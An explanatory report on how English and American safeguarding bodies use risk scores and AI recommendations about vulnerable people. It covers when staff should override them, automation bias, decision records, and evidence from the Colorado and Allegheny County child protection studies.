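# Human override and decision records for AI recommendations about vulnerable people

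## What does AI recommend about vulnerable people, and who makes the decision?

Schools, councils, police forces, health insurers and care agencies use software to help decide which people need protection or care, and how much. The software uses information the organisation already holds about someone, such as referrals, attendance figures, police call-outs or questionnaire answers, to produce a number, a warning, a category or a page of notes. A member of staff usually then decides what to do. A recommendation is any output that steers this decision, whatever the supplier calls it, including the order in which the software lists cases.

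In this report, vulnerable people are children, and adults whose age, illness, disability or circumstances make it hard for them to protect themselves from harm or to challenge a decision. For example, a man with dementia who gets too few hours of home care may never learn that software set the number, so he is unlikely to challenge it.

### Safeguarding and the people who lead it

Safeguarding is the British term for protecting people from abuse, neglect and other serious harm. In England, councils have the duty to make enquiries. NHS England's *Safeguarding accountability and assurance framework* (2026) explains that section 47 of the Children Act 1989 requires a council to find out whether a child is suffering significant harm or is likely to. Section 42 of the Care Act 2014 creates a similar duty towards adults who are experiencing abuse or neglect, or are at risk of it. Schools, hospitals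 and care providers notice signs of harm, report them and help with the enquiry. Each therefore needs a safeguarding lead, the named person responsible for deciding how the organisation responds to these concerns.

In English schools and colleges, that person is the designated safeguarding lead (DSL). The Department for Education sets the rules in *Keeping children safe in education* (2015), statutory guidance that it revises almost every year. The 2026 edition took effect on 1 September 2026 and applies to all schools and colleges in England. *The Role of the Designated Safeguarding Lead*, which reproduces the job description from the 2023 edition, describes a senior member of the leadership team who takes lead responsibility for safeguarding and child protection. That responsibility includes understanding the school's filtering and monitoring systems, so software has been part of the job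 for some years.

The 2023 text also called for "appropriate status and authority". The 2026 edition keeps those words and, as the law firm Wrigleys notes, adds that the DSL must have the skills and experience to do the job effectively. Schools must now have robust cover for the DSL's absences, with clearly identified deputies. In term time the DSL must be available throughout school hours, although monitoring software also runs outside them. Durbridge (2026) explains in *KCSiE 2026* that being available ordinarily means being there in person.

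The Department for Education's *Keeping children safe in education 2026 Government consultation response* (2026) reports that 56% of the designated safeguarding leads and deputies who answered had done the job for more than five years, and 94% felt confident in it. People who reply to a government consultation on safeguarding are probably more engaged than their peers, though. Respondents complained of growing demands, and some, especially in larger schools, wanted the option of a full-time post. The department sets no minimum capacity for the role.

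For schools' own use of AI, the 2026 edition refers staff to the department's policy on generative AI (software that produces text or images). When asked whether this gave enough clarity about managing the risks, 35% of respondents said yes and 23% said no. The rest had no view or thought the question did not apply to them. Some respondents asked for clearer accountability. A policy on generative AI is more relevant to notes drafted by software than to risk scores.

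NHS providers divide the work among several people. NHS England requires a named nurse and a named doctor for safeguarding children, a named midwife where there is a maternity service, a named lead for adult safeguarding, who may come from any relevant profession, and an executive lead. (The framework cites the 2023 edition of the government's multi-agency child protection guidance. The government replaced that edition in March 2026, so anyone tracing a duty to its source should go to the newer text.)

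Councils have no exact equivalent of the DSL. According to the CSA Centre's *Information sharing Whos who in different organisations* (2026), a team or service manager in children's services oversees the social workers and ensures the quality of their assessments. Multi-agency child protection teams become a statutory requirement in 2027, and the Department for Education's *Lead Child Protection Practitioner Standards* describe the practitioner who will lead the formal process in them. In adult social care, the Care Act places the duty on the council as a body, and each council chooses which manager decides whether a concern becomes an enquiry.

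### Four kinds of recommendation

A risk score is a number, or a band such as high, medium or low, that shows how likely a bad outcome is. A call handler on a child protection line might see a score from 1 to 20 next to a report of neglect. The score only ranks people, so the organisation has to set a cut-off above which a score triggers action.

An alert system has a built-in cut-off for when to notify staff. Software on a school's computers might message the designated safeguarding lead (DSL) when a pupil types a phrase about suicide, and otherwise send nothing. The absence of an alert is also an output, because staff can easily take it as a sign that all is well.

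A category of need determines how much money or service a person receives. An assessor might enter an older woman's answers about washing, dressing and memory, and the program would put her in one of eight funding levels. If it places her one level too low, she can get fewer hours of help every week until her classification is changed.

A drafted record is text about a person that software writes and staff then check, such as case notes generated from a recording of a social worker's visit. Whoever opens the file next will make decisions based on what the draft kept and left out, so it can influence them much as a recommendation would, even though it contains no score or proposal. Respondents to the Department for Education raised a related concern about child protection files passed between schools, saying that staff who rely on documents without talking to each other can miss or misread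 important context. The department now recommends that the two schools' designated safeguarding leads speak directly where there are significant concerns.

A system that flags people at risk can raise a false alarm, by flagging someone who is not at risk, or miss a case, by failing to flag someone who is. Suppose a council receives 1,000 referrals, 50 of them about people in serious danger, and its tool flags 40 of those 50 along with one in ten of the other 950. Of the 135 people flagged, 95, or about 70%, are false alarms, and ten people in danger are not flagged. Lowering the tool's cut-off would find more of those ten but raise more false alarms, and raising it would do the reverse. A reviewer cannot tell from these totals whether the tool is right about a particular person.

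### Fixed rules and learned models

Some of this software applies a fixed rule and is not AI in the usual sense. People chose the questions, assigned points to each answer and set the total at which a case becomes urgent. Other software uses a learned model. Developers supply many past cases and their outcomes, and a fitting procedure finds the weights that would have best predicted those outcomes. Both kinds can end with the same arithmetic, which multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a cut-off. More complex models combine their inputs in ways that nobody could write out on a page.

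The difference between a fixed rule and a complex learned model matters most when someone wants to contest the result. Anyone with access to the rule can read it and find the line that goes wrong for a particular person, whereas someone reviewing the model's result may have little more than the number it produced. A model trained on agency databases also predicts the agency's response at least as much as the danger, because the databases record what agencies did and wrote down, such as a child's entry into foster care, and omit harm that no agency noticed.

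Someone still needs the authority to override the output, whether it comes from a points table or a neural network. Both use only the information entered on the form, so neither can account for a fact that the form has no box for. Responsibility also stays with the people and organisations that already held it. The Department for Education says that a school cannot transfer its safeguarding responsibility, even when a third party employs the staff. NHS England similarly says that directors of integrated care boards, the bodies that commission local health services, may delegate the work but not their executive accountability. Both statements concern people and organisations rather than software, but if a school cannot transfer this responsibility to an agency, it presumably cannot transfer it to a program either.

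### One concern, from report to visit

In an invented case, a home-care worker visits an 81-year-old woman who lives with her son, sees a bruise on her forearm and notices that the son answers every question for her. The worker reports this to the council on an online form. The council's software reads the form and the woman's history and ranks the referral as low priority, mainly because the council closed two earlier referrals about her without action. People can step in at six points.

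1. Before any referral arrives, managers choose the tool, its inputs and its cut-off. Their choices affect everyone who comes afterwards.
2. The care worker decides what to report. The bruise has a tick-box. The son's behaviour goes into a free-text field, which this particular tool does not read.
3. The staff who receive the form can correct or complete it before the software runs, or run the software again afterwards.
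4. The manager who reviews the referral can accept the ranking, reject it, or find out more first. This manager reads the free text and rings the care worker, who mentions that the woman flinched when her son came into the room. The manager opens a section 42 enquiry that day.
5. The social worker who visits may learn something that changes the plan again, in either direction.
6. Afterwards the woman, or somebody acting for her, can challenge what the council did, and staff can correct the file. If nobody does, the file feeds the next ranking, just as the two closed referrals fed this one.

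"Human review" usually means the manager's step, but in this case that step depended on an earlier one. Without a free-text field on the form, nothing would have prompted the phone call.

### Override, and two ways of getting it wrong

The manager's decision was an override, which is a human decision that departs from the recommendation. It called for more intervention, which can catch a case that would otherwise be missed. An override can also call for less. If the software had ranked the bruise as urgent, the manager might have lowered its priority, knowing that the woman fell at her day centre in front of several staff. This can spare someone a false alarm, which in safeguarding may mean strangers coming to the door to ask a family about abuse.

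Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output, or lack of output, despite available evidence that it is wrong. A manager with this bias would have read about the son and still left the referral at "low". Algorithm aversion is the tendency to disregard a system even where it would help, often after seeing it make a mistake. For example, a manager who has ignored every ranking since seeing the tool miss a serious case will eventually ignore a good one.

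Organisations can easily count the agreement rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers accept. On its own, this rate shows very little about whether the tool is accurate or the reviewers are careful, because a poor tool could also have a rate of 95% if reviewers accept its recommendations without checking them.

### Three places to put the human

In the invented case, a manager decides each referral, and nothing happens to the woman until then. The council could instead let the software set priorities itself while a manager watches the queue and can step in. That would save a lot of time, but the woman's referral would stay among the low-priority ones until somebody looked for it, and nothing in the system would prompt anyone to do that.

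A third arrangement involves staff only when someone appeals. This can work tolerably for a decision that the person hears about and can contest, such as a cut to a care package. It is close to useless for a missed case, because nobody writes to tell the woman that software ranked her low, and her son is unlikely to appeal on her behalf.

People use the phrase "human in the loop" loosely enough to cover all of these. UK law instead tests for meaningful human involvement, and a decision counts as solely automated if no person really took part in it.

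### What the system writes and what the person writes

The technical log is what a system records automatically, such as inputs, outputs, software version and time. For the referral above, it would show that the tool returned "low" at 10.42 and that a user changed the priority at 11.15, but not the manager's reasons. Those belong in the decision record, which shows what the system recommended, what the human knew (here, the phone call and the flinch), what the human decided and why.

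A decision trail links the decision records, later corrections and outcomes in one person's case. If the woman's file had contained one, the manager could have seen why colleagues closed the two earlier referrals and whether any of them had spoken to her without her son in the room.

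## Why should a safeguarding lead be able to overrule the system?

In the invented case, the manager could open an enquiry that day because nobody had to accept the software's "low" ranking. People defend that freedom on the grounds that staff know things that are missing from the data, the software predicts something other than harm, the people it misjudges can rarely object, and someone has to answer for the result. These arguments do not show that professionals forecast better than formulas, and on the evidence they mostly do not.

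### Facts that the data lack

*The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023) investigated why predictions about individual lives fail, using a long-running American study of families. Hundreds of researchers had already tried to predict the children's school grades at 15 from 12,942 pieces of information gathered between birth and age nine. The best model scored 0.19 on a scale where 0 is no better than predicting the average for every child and 1 is perfect. Lundberg's team then interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many whose children had done much better or much worse than that model predicted.

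Some decisive events happened after the data collection ended. One girl's father died. A boy with a predicted average of 3.15 out of 4 got 1.75 in the term when he took his online classes in the basement, where he played video games. Nobody had recorded some other facts. One girl's mother was involved in dangerous illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour looked after the girl while she got ready for school. The girl reported an average of 3.75, against a prediction of 3.04. Some answers were too coarse. Another girl had ticked "not very close" for her relationship with her mother, who sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police.

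A safeguarding lead often knows facts like these, such as that a violent father moved back in yesterday. But the study gives only limited support for override. Its forecasts were of grades rather than abuse, and they looked six years ahead, which leaves far more time for surprises than a decision about this week. Lundberg and colleagues expect human forecasters to run into the same limits. The decisive fact is also easier to pick out after hearing a whole life story than it was at the time. The findings therefore support override by someone who knows a specific fact that the model lacks, but offer little support for professional intuition in general.

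In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial of a child protection tool in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child. A machine learning model calculated the score from several hundred facts, mostly about the family's past, but did not use the new allegation.

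Staff trained on examples where they should depart from the score. State law requires an investigation when there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history with the agency. A child with a long history will probably score high, but the team should not investigate if the new allegation does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

The trial covered 4,681 children. Where teams could see the score, hospital admissions for injury fell by 21%, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), which is about a ninth of the gap between children who went into foster care and those who did not.

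Teams did not investigate more families overall, or more high-scoring families. They mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes more often in their notes, which suggests that they used the score as a quick summary of a family's past and could focus more on its current situation. The tool's lead developer helps to run the research programme that includes the trial, but the hospital records came from outside the agency and the developers had no access to them.

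### A stand-in for harm

A model trained on agency records predicts a proxy for harm, an outcome that tends to accompany it. In Colorado the proxy was removal into foster care within two years. The chance of removal was less than 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15, and 48% at 20, so even at the top of the scale removal was slightly less likely than not. The teams saw these percentages on screen but seem to have discussed only the score.

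The developers chose to predict removal because it is one of the more reliable signs of serious concern in an agency's own data. But most of the model's predictive power came from the family's past involvement with child protection, and 29% of the children had no such history. Using removal as a proxy for danger can also produce predictable errors. If a council rarely takes 16-year-olds into care, a model that predicts removal will tend to score them low whatever danger they are in, and a lead who knows that has good reason to discount the score.

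The score is still informative. Grimon and Mills compared it with hospital records and found that children with higher scores later had more of the visits associated with maltreatment. This pattern held across the main ethnic and income groups and for both sexes.

Proxies also cause problems when an organisation evaluates its tool. Harm measured in hospitals fell during the trial, but the number of new reports to the agency did not fall detectably. A county that judged the tool only by repeat reports would have seen no clear benefit. Hospital visits are also an imperfect measure, because much abuse never leads to one.

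### People who cannot contest the result

Teams in the Colorado county investigated about 30% of reports. Some of the other families received voluntary services or a visit from the police. The rest heard nothing and often never learned that anyone had reported them, so they could not appeal. Staff could not have explained the score to families anyway, because the screen showed no reasons for it, and the designers and the county had agreed not to disclose which facts the final model used.

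This argument supports a check by somebody, but not necessarily by the safeguarding lead. A council could pay for independent advocates or audit a sample of low-scoring cases. The same complaint applies to decisions made without software, but software makes the problem larger because one badly chosen weight affects every similar child at once. When a case is missed, though, the lead has an advantage over any appeals body because a worried teacher or care worker may already be in contact with them.

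### Someone has to answer for the decision

An organisation cannot fairly hold a safeguarding lead to account for a decision the lead could not change. If staff must accept every score the system gives, the people who chose the system and set its cut-off have in effect made the decision and should answer for it.

A safeguarding lead needs to understand the system as well as have the power to overrule it. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes American agencies that rushed to adopt "something" to prove that their practice was scientific, without making sure that the people involved understood how the model worked or how to check it for fairness. A lead in such an agency could have full authority to overrule the tool and still have no idea why it ranked a child low. In that case, the lead's authority would mainly provide the agency with someone to blame.

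### A worked example with 10,000 people

Suppose a council holds records on 10,000 people, of whom 200 are at risk of serious harm. Its tool flags 80% of those 200 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,800.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,140 flags, 160 are right, or 14%. That is seven times the rate among all 10,000 people, so the flag is worth having. But if staff simply follow the tool, they will open 980 enquiries into people who are not at risk and none into 40 people who are. (The council could truthfully say that its tool is right about 90% of people. A tool that never flagged anyone would be right about 98%.)

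Now suppose staff ring someone who knows each flagged person, and as a result drop 80% of the false alarms but also 5% of the correct flags. That leaves 196 false alarms and 152 correct flags, so 44% of the remaining flags are right, but eight people who needed a flag have lost it. If staff had instead dropped half the flags at random, still only 14% of the rest would be right, and 80 people at risk would have lost their flags. Dropping a flag is useful only when the reviewer has learned something that helps distinguish correct flags from false alarms.

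However carefully staff check the flags, they will not reach the other 40 people at risk, who are among the 8,860 people with no flag. The council cannot investigate everyone, but it can act on new information. Suppose an unflagged boy tells a teaching assistant that he is scared to go home, and that unflagged people who are at risk are 50 times as likely to say something like this as those who are not. Before he spoke, the odds that he was at risk were 40 to 8,820, or about 1 to 220. Multiplying by 50 gives odds of about 1 to 4.4, a probability of 18%.

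The boy is now more likely to be at risk than the average flagged person, but the tool may still not flag him. A lead who could dismiss flags but not act without one would have to leave him where he is.

The two mistakes also cause different harms. A needless enquiry uses staff time and can frighten a family or make them wary of asking for help later. A missed case leaves someone in danger, possibly for years, and staff may never find out. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* reports a similar dispute about suicide prediction. Critics of the models fear "excessive intrusion or coercion" for the many flagged patients who would never die by suicide, and "false reassurance" about patients the model wrongly rates as low-risk.

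Following every flag in the example means about six needless enquiries for each person found, compared with about 220 if staff investigated unflagged people at random. Whether six is too many depends on how an enquiry affects a family and how much it helps someone at risk, which the tool's accuracy figures don't measure. The answer also depends on the step staff are considering, because a phone call needs much less certainty than taking a child into care.

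### Formulas have often predicted better

The arithmetic above assumed that the phone calls improved the decisions. Researchers have debated for some 70 years whether a professional's judgement adds anything to a forecast. They compare clinical prediction, in which a professional weighs the information, with statistical prediction, in which a formula does. The results tend to count against override.

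*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reviewed 136 studies on a wide range of subjects and found the formula "almost invariably equal to or superior" to the professional. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) looked only at mental health practitioners. Across 92 comparisons from 67 studies, it found that statistical methods were somewhat more accurate.

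Child welfare has had the same argument, which some call the "risk assessment wars". *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Risk Assessment Tools in Child Health* cites D'Andrade and colleagues, who reviewed seven tools in 2008 and found that those derived from statistics predicted better than those based on expert consensus.

*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) notes that statistical models also did better than clinicians when the clinicians could collect whatever information they preferred. A defender of override therefore cannot attribute all of the professionals' poorer performance to researchers giving them only the information used in the formula.

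The most direct evidence on override comes from criminal justice. *Developmental and Psychological Profiles, Risk Assessment, and Recidivism* summarises a meta-analysis of 118 studies covering more than 45,000 sexual offenders. Scoring tools predicted reoffending much better than unstructured judgement. When clinicians adjusted the scores, a kind of override, the forecasts tended to get worse.

Professionals miss a lot of cases too. *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score* cites a 2019 meta-analysis by Woodford and colleagues, in which clinicians identified only 31% of the people who later harmed themselves and wrongly predicted self-harm in 15% of those who did not. At those rates, reviewers of the 10,000 people above would find 62 of the 200 at risk and raise 1,470 false alarms, so only 4% of their flags would be right. Self-harm is not abuse, and the tool in the example is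 invented, so these figures don't allow a fair comparison between professionals and the tool. They are still a good reason not to treat human judgement as the safe default.

A professional's confidence is also a poor guide to whether they are right. In *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, therapists predicted whether patients would stop injuring themselves. The therapists were right 63% of the time and a machine learning model was right 67% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding the therapists' predictions to the model did not improve it, and more confident therapists were not detectably more accurate.

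Not every review favours formulas over professional judgement. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concluded that diagnostic rules in medicine are "rarely superior to clinical judgment". In its comparisons, no rule both missed fewer diagnoses and cleared more patients than clinicians did. The review tested rules as replacements for judgement, and they may perform differently when clinicians use them as support. Many of the older reviews pooled medicine with fields as distant as finance, so the size of any advantage formulas have in safeguarding is uncertain.

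Discretion also means that two managers can treat the same facts differently. The Australian government's argument for forbidding staff to overrule a tool is consistency. Discretion can let prejudice affect decisions too. In the Colorado trial, teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average risk than other children with similar risk. When teams could see the score, the rates were comparable. The whole trial included only 170 Black children, so the true size of the gap is very uncertain.

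The formula was also biased. Grimon and Mills estimate that choosing cases by score alone, and investigating the highest-scoring 30%, would have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than the unaided teams did, with no sign that this would have made those children safer.

### What a better forecast leaves open

A safeguarding lead should be able to overrule the system because staff sometimes know a decisive fact that it didn't have, even if it is right more often on average. If the system ranks a toddler as low risk and a doctor then finds an unexplained fracture, its record with thousands of other children hardly matters.

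Professionals probably see exceptions more often than they exist, which would explain why their adjustments made the reoffending scores worse. In a sound override, the lead therefore names a fact that the tool did not count. A lead who raises a child's priority because "we know this family well" may be counting the same history twice if the tool already includes past referrals. This was easier for the Colorado teams, because they knew that the score covered the family's past but not the new allegation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses a similar tool, were able to override many wrong scores appropriately.

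Even with a perfect forecast of risk, someone would still have to decide what to do about it. Suppose two children both score 19. A social worker visited the first last month and the family already has regular support, but nobody from the agency has ever met the second. An investigation would probably add little for the first child but a great deal for the second. In Colorado, 30% of the children with the highest score had already been investigated by the agency in the year before the new report. Grimon and Mills think this helps explain why teams were no more likely to investigate high-scoring children than low-scoring ones, though they did not observe staff reasoning this way.

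Some professions use a compromise called structured professional judgement. The professional works through a fixed list of proven risk factors, then decides on an overall rating of low, moderate or high. According to *“Don’t know” scores should be considered when assessing violence risk for youth*, this predicts about as well as pure scoring, although the meta-analysis of sexual offenders placed it between scoring and unstructured judgement. Treatment settings tend to prefer it because the individual details help staff plan what to do, but its flexibility may let bias back in.

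The law ruled out a direct test of whether the Colorado county could have protected children better by handing the decision to the algorithm, so Grimon and Mills estimated the answer. They assumed that the county investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, and that no child came to extra harm when the algorithm cancelled an investigation that staff would have made. The second assumption favours the algorithm. The teams with the tool still did slightly better under realistic assumptions, but the difference in harm was well within the range of chance. The trial therefore does not prove that the teams kept children safer than the algorithm alone would have, but it suggests that leaving them free to disagree with the score did no detectable harm to children's safety. Those teams had to decide unanimously, whereas a school's designated safeguarding lead may decide alone, with no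 colleague to question a weak reason for overriding.

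## Do trained staff notice when the system is wrong?

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed staff false scores about real children. This allowed a direct test of whether staff notice errors, which researchers could not ethically have set up themselves. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, examines the effects of the fault using decisions that the county's staff made in 2016 and 2017.

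### The Allegheny tool and its fault

In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million people, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate each reported concern about a child. Since August 2016, screeners have also seen the output of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a machine learning model that uses county records on matters such as past child protection cases, welfare payments and criminal justice.

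At the time of the study, the tool predicted the chance that the county would place each child in a report outside the home and the chance that someone would report the child again. It turned each prediction into a score from 1 to 20 and showed the screener the highest score in the family. If one child scored 15 for a new report and a brother scored 17 for placement, the screener saw 17. When any child's placement score reached 18, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in". The screener could still drop the report if a supervisor approved.

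The fault was in the database queries that supplied the tool with facts. Some returned zero when they should have returned a number or a yes, so a family with several past cases on file could count as having none. Most of the scores that screeners saw were right or nearly right, but some were far off, and some families got the mandatory label by mistake or should have got it and didn't. The county found the fault, disclosed it and recalculated the scores. Nobody could reproduce the faulty scores afterwards, so the study depended on the county having kept the scores as staff saw them.

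### What the screeners did

De-Arteaga and her colleagues excluded reports without a score, reports the county was legally required to investigate, and reports about families already under investigation. Screeners had a real choice on the remaining 11,802 reports.

The screeners did use the tool. After it arrived, the share of reports they sent for investigation rose from 58% to 71% among those whose correct score called for the mandatory label. The share of all reports they sent stayed at about 45%, probably because the county investigates as many as it has staff for.

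But screeners still used their own judgment. They investigated 66% of the cases shown as mandatory and 57% of those wrongly shown as mandatory. The difference was much larger for scores that were too low. Among cases with a shown score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. When the correct score called for the mandatory label, they investigated at roughly the same rate even if the placement score shown was more than 12 points too low.

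Social workers' later decisions suggest that the staff chose well. After visiting a family, a social worker decides whether to open a case and provide services. Among the investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers did so for more than half of the underestimated ones and 15% of the rest.

The screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. Below the top band, the researchers found no clear sign that staff investigated overestimated cases any less often than correctly scored cases with the same displayed score. In the top band, staff investigated the wrongly labelled cases somewhat less often, but they still investigated 57% of them. A social worker visited each of those families, in some cases perhaps only because a database query had failed.

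### Noticing an error, or not needing to

In this study, a score counts as "wrong" if it differs from the corrected score, which is itself only a forecast of placements and new reports. A child whose score should have been 12 instead of 19 may still have been in danger. The 57% therefore includes both cases where staff deferred to a false label and cases they would have investigated anyway because of what the caller said, and the percentages don't show how many there were of each.

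Screeners could have produced these results without noticing an error. Suppose a caller describes a toddler left alone overnight, and the file lists two earlier placements that the tool has counted as zero. A screener who listens to the caller and reads the file will probably send an investigator whether the screen shows 12 or 19, without suspecting a fault. De-Arteaga and her colleagues think that screeners might have discovered the glitch if the tool had displayed the facts behind each score, which implies that they had not discovered it. The study is good evidence that the screeners were not relying on the score alone, but much weaker evidence that they could tell a bad score from a good one.

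The same three researchers published a more thorough analysis in 2022, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. It allowed for the month, the type of allegation and the individual screener, since some screeners investigate more readily than others. The sample differed slightly (10,946 reports after the launch, of which screeners investigated 57%), but the researchers again concluded that staff overrode the tool appropriately in most cases. However, they found "a slight tendency of automation bias" where dropping a report needed a supervisor's approval.

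The researchers' estimates imply that a mistaken mandatory label roughly doubled the odds of an investigation, although the data fit anything from no effect to a fourfold increase. Investigations that followed a mistaken label also led to services or a reopened case less often than others with a similar corrected score. Neither result met the strict significance threshold the researchers had set.

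They also warn that the fault did not affect reports at random. By one of their estimates, when two reports should have had the same score, screeners were more likely to investigate the one shown with a falsely low score than the one shown with the correct score. A falsely low score can hardly have made them more worried, so the affected reports were probably more alarming in some other way. That would account for part of the gap between 60% and 30%.

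### The conditions behind the result

The researchers could not change the working conditions to see which ones mattered. Based on their analysis and conversations with county staff, they give most credit to two of the conditions.

The first is access to the source data. Screeners heard about the allegation and could open the records the tool drew on. The fault had corrupted the tool's inputs but not the records, so anyone who opened the file could see the right facts. This kind of error was fairly easy to work around. Opening the file may not help if the record itself is wrong, or if the model gives far too much weight to one item in it.

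The second is the screeners' experience from before the tool. The county had trained them to decide without a score, so they knew how to read the raw records. De-Arteaga and her colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well, but they cannot answer the question.

Allegheny's experienced screeners had little chance to find out when they had misread a file. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) point out in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that screeners did not learn what happened to a family after they made their recommendation, whether or not the county investigated.

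The tool also gave no reasons for its scores. A list of the facts behind each score might have helped screeners notice the false zeros, but it might equally have led screeners to think they did not need to open the file.

Grimon and Mills credit similar conditions, along with group discussion, for the good results of their Colorado trial. The teams looked up the score in at least 73% of the decisions where they could, although nobody penalised them for ignoring it. An organisation should not expect to match either county's results if it shows staff a score and a summary, keeps the underlying records on another system and recruits people who have never worked without the tool.

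### Evidence that overrides can make things worse

Grimon and Mills also describe a pattern of poor overrides in earlier research. Some of the clearest examples come from courts, where judges see a risk assessment but can depart from it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* summarises a 2019 study by Alex Albright of bail decisions in Kentucky, where the racial gap in detention grew after the state introduced a risk tool. Judges' freedom to overrule the tool contributed to this unfairness. Judges in whiter counties followed the tool more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black.

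Another study in the same summary closely parallels Allegheny. Bushway and colleagues (2012) looked at sentencing recommendations in Maryland that were wrong because of human error in preparing them. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and discount those that were mistakenly harsh.

The screeners were better at catching scores that were too low, which led to more investigations, while the judges were better at catching recommendations that were too severe. A safeguarding lead may well also correct errors in one direction better than in the other, and the overall override rate would not show this.

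Laboratory work gives little reason to treat disagreement with a tool as a sign of insight. In one experiment that De-Arteaga and her colleagues cite, researchers compared online workers' predictions of which defendants would reoffend with those of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. The two sets of predictions differed systematically, but the researchers could not use the differences to make better predictions. In another experiment, participants overrode highly reliable forecasts.

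Business research is more mixed. The 2022 analysis cites several studies in which managers made results worse by overriding automated systems for prices or stock. In one of the more favourable studies, shop managers improved on an automatic ordering system because they considered the cost of handling goods in the store, which the system left out. A safeguarding lead may similarly know a fact that the tool does not include.

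Errors in a forecast are also harder to spot than errors in a task like labelling images, where anyone can see that a program has called a dog a cat. A reviewer cannot tell by looking at a child whether the county will place her in care within two years, so even a careful reviewer will often have no way to know that a particular score is wrong.

### Do staff correct a racial bias in the tool?

A recommendation can pass on a bias even if it is not binding. *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022) notes that recommendations at key stages of a decision can have an "immense impact on final outcomes". In Allegheny County, about 13.5% of residents are Black, but more than half of the reports to child protection involve a Black child. The county's tool does not use race as an input, but it uses past contact with child protection, the courts and the jail, and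 Black families may have had more of that contact for reasons other than danger to their children.

*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compares what screeners did with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child whom the tool rated high-risk. The county has never used the tool that way, so the last row of the table is hypothetical.

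| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Stapleton and colleagues conclude that staff reduced the disparity in the tool, which is true in the sense that staff did not carry out everything it recommended. But the racial gap in the staff's own decisions hardly changed when the tool arrived, so they may have prevented a wider gap without doing much to narrow the existing one. The hypothetical rule would also have led to investigations of more children of both races, which could explain part of its wider gap. A fairer test would set the cut-off so that the tool selected the same number of children for investigation as the screeners did.

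The researchers had finished an earlier version of this analysis when the county told them that it used different data and that the variable identifying individual children contained errors. In that version, screeners with the tool had investigated 61.8% of Black children and 52.8% of white children. The corrected data lowered both figures by about ten points.

The new data reversed the comparison of accuracy. The tool alone had appeared to be right about 51.0% of children and the screeners about 46.5%, but the figures became 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the screeners. Stapleton and colleagues no longer claim to know which is more accurate. They also doubt that the comparison is fair to staff, because it judges them on outcomes that the tool was built to predict but they were not trying to predict. An investigation can itself lead to a placement, which affects whether the prediction looks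 right.

Rittenhouse and colleagues examined 79,725 reports, mostly of neglect, from January 2010 to September 2019 to see whether the tool had changed the gap between Black and white families. Before the tool, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. Afterwards, that gap was 3.3 points smaller. The gap in how often the county removed a child from home within three months also fell, by about 1.7 points, roughly half.

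The narrowing was greatest among the highest-scoring reports, where the default is to investigate. This suggests that it came from screeners following the recommendation more evenly, not from their overrides. The finding favours the tool and complicates the case for discretion.

But these findings need some caution, partly because two of the three researchers helped build the tool. They also assumed that, without the tool, the rates for Black and white families would have moved in parallel, which they tested against earlier years but could not prove. They judged whether decisions had improved using later removals from home, the same outcome the tool predicts. The 2022 analysis by De-Arteaga and her colleagues, which used data up to December 2017, found no significant change in racial disparities after the launch and no sign that screeners overrode the tool differently for Black and white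 children.

The studies use different comparisons, so they conflict less than they first appear to. The tool alone would probably have produced a wider gap than the screeners did. Giving the screeners the tool probably did not widen their gap and may have narrowed it. None of this shows that staff recognise discriminatory recommendations.

### The reasons staff give

The Allegheny figures record what screeners decided but not what they were thinking. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, 2026) provides better evidence of workers' thinking because it draws on verbatim transcripts of child protection workers discussing cases in Douglas County, Colorado, which uses a similar tool.

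The workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When the score differed from their own view, they said that the algorithm gave too much weight to history or to particular risk factors, or that it lacked context. They seldom changed a decision to match the score. They did not object in principle to using algorithms.

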